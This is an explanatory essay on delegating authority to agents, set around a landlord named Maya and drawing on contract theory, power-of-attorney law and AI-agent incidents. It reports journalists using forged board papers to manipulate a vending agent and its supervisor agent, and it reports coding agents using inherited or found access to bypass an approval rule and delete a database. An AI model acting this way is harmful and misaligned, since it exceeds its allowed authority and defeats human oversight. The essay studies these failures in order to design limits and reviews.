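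The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and included Seymour. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter produced forged company papers and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's approval power and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

The better model and the supervisor were introduced together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped at first. The supervision did have a weakness. Seymour heard about the board from Claudius, whom the reporter had already fooled, and had no separate way to check. An email to a real director would have been more useful than a second opinion from a similar model. A till that blocked prices below cost would also have kept prices up, whatever either agent believed.

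The trial may overstate the risk in ordinary use. The journalists were trying to break the system, and Logan Graham of Anthropic told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions available to customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs also thought Claudius might have failed because its context window had filled up, as happened to Summer Yue's agent.

### The £4,800 roof

Maya's instructions let the agent spend up to £500 a job and £1,500 a month, so it can truthfully tell the roofer that it has no power to accept. This gives him less reason to keep pressing the agent, though he may turn to Maya instead and try to deceive her.

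He could also claim that the case is an exception. If Maya has added the £1,500 emergency line, his story fits it as long as he rings while she is on a plane. She should therefore require evidence from someone else for the exception, such as a photograph from the tenant, and have her sister check it before unlocking the second card.

The agent still needs judgment to find out what is true. It should ask the tenant about leaks, get an independent roofer to look, and read the lease, because the building's owner may be responsible for the roof and the agent can't learn that from the spending limit. If rain is coming and the damage is real, a temporary cover for £300 would be within the limit and give Maya time to decide.

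If the agent thinks the repair is 60% likely to be needless, paying for it would waste £2,880 on average. Waiting a day for Maya's answer adds £200 of damage if the repair is needed, which averages £80 given the 40% chance that it is. Asking also costs her £3. Waiting is worthwhile if she has more than about a 3% chance of catching a needless repair, so the roofer's deadline is a poor reason not to ask her.

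If the roofer forwards an email in which Maya seems to approve the full price, the agent should check with her through a number it already had. She could make this a rule: "Only I can raise these limits. If anyone else says I have, ring me on the number I gave you before I left." This rule specifies who can change the agent's authority and lets the agent judge everything the roofer says about the roof.

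The agent might still believe the roofer and agree to ten invoices of £480. The monthly cap would stop the card after three payments, or £1,440. But unless Maya looked at her statements, he could collect the rest over the next three months.

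## Reviewing, revising and ending the authority

At the end of the month, Maya finds three payments of £480 to the same roofer on her bank statement. Her instructions allowed all three, so the instructions need to change. She could cap payments to any one tradesman, require a second quote for roof work, or dismiss the agent. If the agent is an AI system, she can just send it new terms, but staff at a letting office may compare them with the old ones and resent the difference.

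### How the first terms affect later changes

Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, suggest that people judge a result against the best one their contract allows. Suppose a caterer agrees to cook for a wedding for between £4,000 and £5,000. The caterer feels entitled to £5,000, and the customer to a price of £4,000. Whoever is disappointed does what the contract requires but withholds goodwill, which Hart and Moore call shading. The caterer might refuse to discuss last-minute worries, and the customer might pay late.

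In their model, each side's shading costs the other a fraction *θ* of the disappointment. Whatever fee the two settle on, their disappointments add up to £1,000, so with *θ* = 0.2 they lose £200 between them. A fixed fee would avoid this, but they couldn't adjust it if costs changed.

Hart and Moore propose fixing the terms on which the two sides' interests are opposed, such as the fee, and leaving the tasks more open. Suppose the best inspection day for Maya varies from month to month and is always inconvenient for the agent. Getting her way is worth £40 to her and costs the agent £15. If she keeps the right to choose and *θ* is 0.5, shading costs her £7.50. If they fix a day now, it will be the wrong one half the time, which wastes £12.50 on average. She should therefore keep the right to choose. If getting her way were worth only £25 to her, fixing the day would waste £5 on average and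 be the better option. In general, she should keep the right to choose if getting her way is worth more to her than 1 + 2*θ* times what it costs the agent.

Revising a fixed term is awkward on this theory. If Maya raises the fee after one difficult month, the agent may expect more in ordinary months too. Hart and Moore think any flexibility in the price should be written into the contract from the start. They add that courts are more willing to accept a later change if there is an objective reason for it, such as extra work. Even a fee that was fair at first can cause resentment if it is fixed for five years and falls far below what other agents earn. A shorter contract may therefore be better.

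Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory on students in Zurich. Their paper has the same main title, *Contracts as Reference Points*. In the main version of the experiment, 68 buyers and 68 sellers traded over 15 rounds. Each buyer offered either a fixed price or a price range, and sellers competed for the contract in an auction that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. Chance then set the seller's cost at 20 points (80% of the time) or 80 points. A fixed price was always too low to cover the high cost, so when the cost was high, no trade took place and each side got 10 points. With a range, the buyer chose the price after seeing the cost.

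The seller then chose normal or low quality. Low quality cut the good's value to the buyer from 140 points to 100 and cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

| | Fixed price | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | No trade | 70% |
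| Buyer's average earnings | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average earnings | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers were paid more with a price range than with a fixed price, but provided lower quality. If sellers had always provided normal quality, a buyer and seller would together have earned an average of 108 points with a range and 100 with a fixed price. They actually earned about 96 with either, so low quality cancelled out the advantage of flexibility. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never chose low quality, 24 chose it only with a price range, and 10 clearly contradicted the theory.

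When Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the range from 140 to 95, sellers shaded less. When they set the terms at random instead of by auction, sellers shaded significantly more under fixed prices. A fee that the agent won in open competition may therefore cause less resentment than the same fee imposed by Maya. In a later experiment, reported in *How do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder let buyers make non-binding promises about the price or revise the contract. The main effect remained, but having these options changed how people judged the results even when nobody used them.

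Maya should therefore tell a letting office at the start that she will review the limits after a month, so that the office doesn't come to see the initial limits as permanent.

### Principles for events nobody foresaw

A review date doesn't settle what is fair when something unexpected happens. In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2023) propose that the two sides discuss and agree to six principles in advance: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. They define loyalty as treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity as sharing burdens and rewards in proportion.

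Suppose a flood doubles the letting agent's work. Maya could pay £600 for extra help, which would save the agent £900 of trouble. If each cares only about their own position, she offers nothing and the agent feels entitled to all of it. In Frydlinger and Hart's model, each side instead looks for the share of the help that maximises

(1 − *λ*) × (own gain)^*ρ* + *λ* × (other side's gain)^*ρ*,

where *λ* is the weight given to the other side and *ρ* describes how readily they trade one gain for the other. They assume that signing up to the principles raises *λ*. With *λ* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.5, Maya offers to pay for 40% of the help, and the agent thinks 77% would be fair. With *θ* = 0.2, the combined loss from too little help and from shading falls from £480 to about £247. They still disagree, but by less.

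Frydlinger and Hart's main case is a contract between a Canadian health authority and a group of hospital doctors on Vancouver Island. Family doctors were doing less hospital work, so the group's workload grew, but the authority didn't pay for more hours. Some of the doctors refused to admit emergency patients, and in 2015 the authority suspended some doctors' hospital privileges. In 2018 the two sides signed a new contract with guiding principles. When the pandemic cut patient numbers by 60% in 2020, they agreed to keep all the doctors employed on reduced hours.

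The evidence for the principles is encouraging but limited. It comes from a few successful cases, and the method also included regular meetings and a shared plan, so the principles may not fully explain the success. Frydlinger, a lawyer, helped develop the method and advises companies on it. But Frydlinger and Hart also cite an experiment by Brandts and colleagues (2016), in which free conversation reduced shading so much that flexible contracts became more profitable for both sides than rigid ones.

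Under Maya's grant, the agent must already do what she would want when the other lines don't cover something. In a grant to a letting office, she could add a promise: "If something neither of us expected makes your work much harder, we'll share the cost fairly."

### Changes that happen automatically

Maya can also write some revisions in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them later. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied one way to do this in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). An entrepreneur with no money wants to build a business, partly for the satisfaction of running it, while an investor cares only about the return. Their contract can't specify every later decision, but it can make the right to decide depend on something both can verify, such as the firm's earnings. If neither of them would always choose well, it can be best for the entrepreneur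 to keep control after good results and for the investor to take over after bad ones. A loan works similarly, since the lender gains power over the firm when the firm misses a payment.

Maya could have her sister take over from the agent if the rent is two months late. Suppose the agent's decisions are worth £300 more than her sister's in ordinary times, but her sister's are worth £1,000 more in a crisis. If the chance of a crisis is 20%, keeping the agent in charge loses £200 on average compared with always having the right person in charge, and having her sister in charge throughout loses £240. A rule that picks the wrong person one time in ten, in either situation, loses £44. The rule should rely on Maya's bank statement, because the agent could delay reporting the missed rent.

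The agent's freedom can also change gradually. In *Repeated Delegation* (2020), Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos consider an agent who repeatedly decides whether to approve projects. Both sides benefit from each project, but only the principal pays for it, so the agent is tempted to approve bad ones. The principal sees which projects the agent approves but not how good they are, and she can't commit to keeping her promises. The best arrangement works like an expense account whose balance grows while the agent holds back and shrinks with each project, so approving a bad project leaves less for good ones later. The account has a ceiling because the principal wouldn't honour a promise of unlimited freedom. In the long run, the agent has less freedom and misses some good projects.

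Maya's £1,500 monthly cap creates the opposite incentive. An agent with £600 left on the last day of the month loses nothing by approving a needless £400 paint job. If unspent money carried over, the job would reduce what the agent could spend later. But a dishonest roofer could take more from a larger balance, so Maya might cap the balance at £2,000 and keep the £500 limit on each job. The incentive to save depends on the agent wanting to keep its freedom to spend, which is plausible for a letting office but uncertain for an AI system.

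### When the goal leaves something out

Some problems develop too slowly to set off a trigger. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models one of them. In its model, a principal cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, but the goal she gives a machine mentions only some of them. The machine keeps improving those and eventually takes everything it can from the others.

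Suppose Maya cares about rent and upkeep but rewards her agent only for rent. The agent has ten hours a month and at first spends two on rent and eight on upkeep. Each month it moves another hour from upkeep to rent. The work is worth £100 × (√*r* + √*u*) a month to her, where *r* and *u* are the hours spent on rent and upkeep.

| Month | Hours on rent | Hours on upkeep | Value of the rent work | Total value to Maya |
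|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | £141 | £424 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | £224 | £447 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | £283 | £424 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | £316 | £316 |

The agent's results on rent improve every month, but the total rises at first and then falls below its starting level. If Maya waited until month six to check, the total would be the same as at the start, and she might conclude that nothing had changed. If she checked both rent and upkeep every month, she would see the total falling after month three and could tell the agent to move some hours back.

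In this example, she can lose only a limited amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain conditions, pursuing any incomplete goal for long enough makes the principal's losses arbitrarily large. They assume that she always wants more of every feature, that improving one eventually takes resources from another, and that the machine keeps optimising. The result may not hold if the features improve together, as when a well-kept flat attracts higher rent, or if the machine stops once the result is good enough.

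They also show that the principal can do better by updating the goal regularly. She must do this before the neglected features decline too far and know which ones matter most at that point, and the machine must accept the new goal. It also helps if the machine leaves anything its goal doesn't mention unchanged. Harm can be harder to reverse in practice than in the model. For example, moving hours back to upkeep won't undo the damage to Maya's building from months of damp.

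### Ending the authority

A principal can usually revoke an agent's authority at any time, although she may owe compensation if she promised to keep the agent on. She has to tell people about the revocation, because under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act a bank that hasn't heard of it can still rely on the document. A new power of attorney doesn't cancel an old one unless it includes wording that does so, and the passage of time alone doesn't end the agent's authority.

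Some events end an agent's authority automatically. Under the act, a spouse's authority ends as soon as either spouse files for divorce, unless the document provides otherwise. This default protects people who forget to update the document while dealing with a divorce. It also fits what lawyers wanted when NCCUSL surveyed them while drafting the act. The survey drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, and more than 70% wanted a divorce to end a spouse's authority.

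Suppose Maya has an accident abroad and loses the capacity to make decisions. An ordinary English power of attorney ends then, so her agent can no longer use it to pay for repairs or sign a new lease. A lasting power of attorney can continue, and an American power continues by default. NCCUSL chose that default because it believed most people would rather keep their own agent than have a court appoint a guardian. But Maya can't revise her agent's instructions when her needs have changed the most.

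An earlier version of the American act let a conservator, the person a court appoints to manage someone's property, revoke the power just as the principal could. The current act leaves that decision to the court, and the agent keeps the authority until a judge limits, suspends or ends it. This respects the principal's choice of agent but gives a dishonest agent more time to misuse the authority.

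The act therefore lets many people ask a court to review what the agent has done, including the principal's spouse, parents, descendants and carers, and the officials who protect vulnerable adults. If the principal still has the capacity to revoke the power, she can have the case dismissed, so relatives can't use the court to overrule her. In England, the Court of Protection can cancel a lasting power if the attorney acts against her best interests and she can no longer revoke it. A judge should make this decision because relatives may gain from it, as Pulitzer's sons did.

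Some principals try to keep control for longer with a power that takes effect only if they lose capacity. Someone has to decide when that has happened. Under the American act, the principal can name that person, and otherwise a doctor or psychologist may decide. If the principal is missing or detained, a lawyer, judge or suitable official can confirm it. The agent shouldn't decide, because an agent who wants to ignore the principal's orders could declare her incapable.

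Maya could make a lasting power before she leaves and ask her sister to read the agent's monthly reports. She could also let her sister suspend the agent but not give it more authority. If her sister made a mistake, the flat might go a few weeks without repairs, but nobody could sell it.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An AI agent's access can also outlast the reason for it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 44 of them, authority granted for one purpose spread to another. The agent had a lot of autonomy in 28 of these and little in 16. The counts come from public databases and don't show how common the problem is. Many cases probably go unreported, because nobody notices an unused permission until something goes wrong.

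In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but the engineer's access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer had this access because of their own role, and the approval rule no longer worked once software could use that access.

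In another incident, a coding agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, that someone had created for managing web addresses. The token could also delete live data, and the agent used it to erase a company's database and backups in about nine seconds. Reviewing what the token could do might have prevented this, but reviewing the agent's past actions would not have, because it hadn't used that power before.

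Withdrawing access may also come too late. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning saved copies of material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. If Maya cuts off her agent's access to her email, the agent may still have notes about what it read.

Wang and colleagues found that users often had to choose between leaving an agent fully active and switching it off. Maya should set up separate permissions for reading email, sending it and spending money, so that she can freeze the card while the agent continues to answer the tenant.

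### Maya's review

Maya should have the agent log each payment, along with the quotes it compared, the line of her instructions it relied on, and whether it asked her first. It should also log the jobs it turned down, since refusing useful repairs costs her money too. She should keep the log where the agent can't alter old entries. She should also compare it with her bank statement, because an agent that has been deceived will record false information as fact.

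Once a month, she reads the log, checks three jobs at random with the tenant or another tradesman, and asks about something she hasn't set as a goal, such as damp. She also lists every password, token and card the agent can use and cancels any it no longer needs. Some events should prompt an earlier review, much as a 10% fall prompts a notice to an investor:

| What happens | What Maya does |
|---|---|
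| One tradesman receives a second payment within a month | Checks the work before the agent pays more |
| The flat has been empty for three weeks | Compares the rent with similar flats and reconsiders the goal |
| The agent uses the emergency allowance | Checks the evidence within a week |
| The agent goes beyond a written limit | Suspends that permission until she knows why |
| The developer changes the model or the software that runs it | Restores the original limits for a month |

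After her experience with the roofer, she should add a limit of £500 a month for each tradesman. That would have stopped him after one payment and saved her £960. She doesn't need to lower the limit for other repairs. If the agent is a letting office, she shouldn't cut its fee at the same time.

She should widen limits more slowly than she narrows them. Even 20 repairs without a problem are limited evidence, because an agent that gets one job in ten wrong has a 12% chance of that record. Her own approvals are weaker evidence, since people often approve things they shouldn't. If independent checks also go well, she might raise the limit for plumbing, where she can compare prices easily, from £500 to £600 and watch the results for two months. A good record on repairs doesn't justify letting the agent sign longer leases.

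Each permission should end when its purpose does. Maya could write: "You may read my email until the new tenant has signed. All your other permissions end on the day I return, unless I renew them in writing." On that day, she should cancel the agent's card and passwords, delete any instructions it has stored, and tell the bank, the tenant and the plumber that the agent no longer acts for her.
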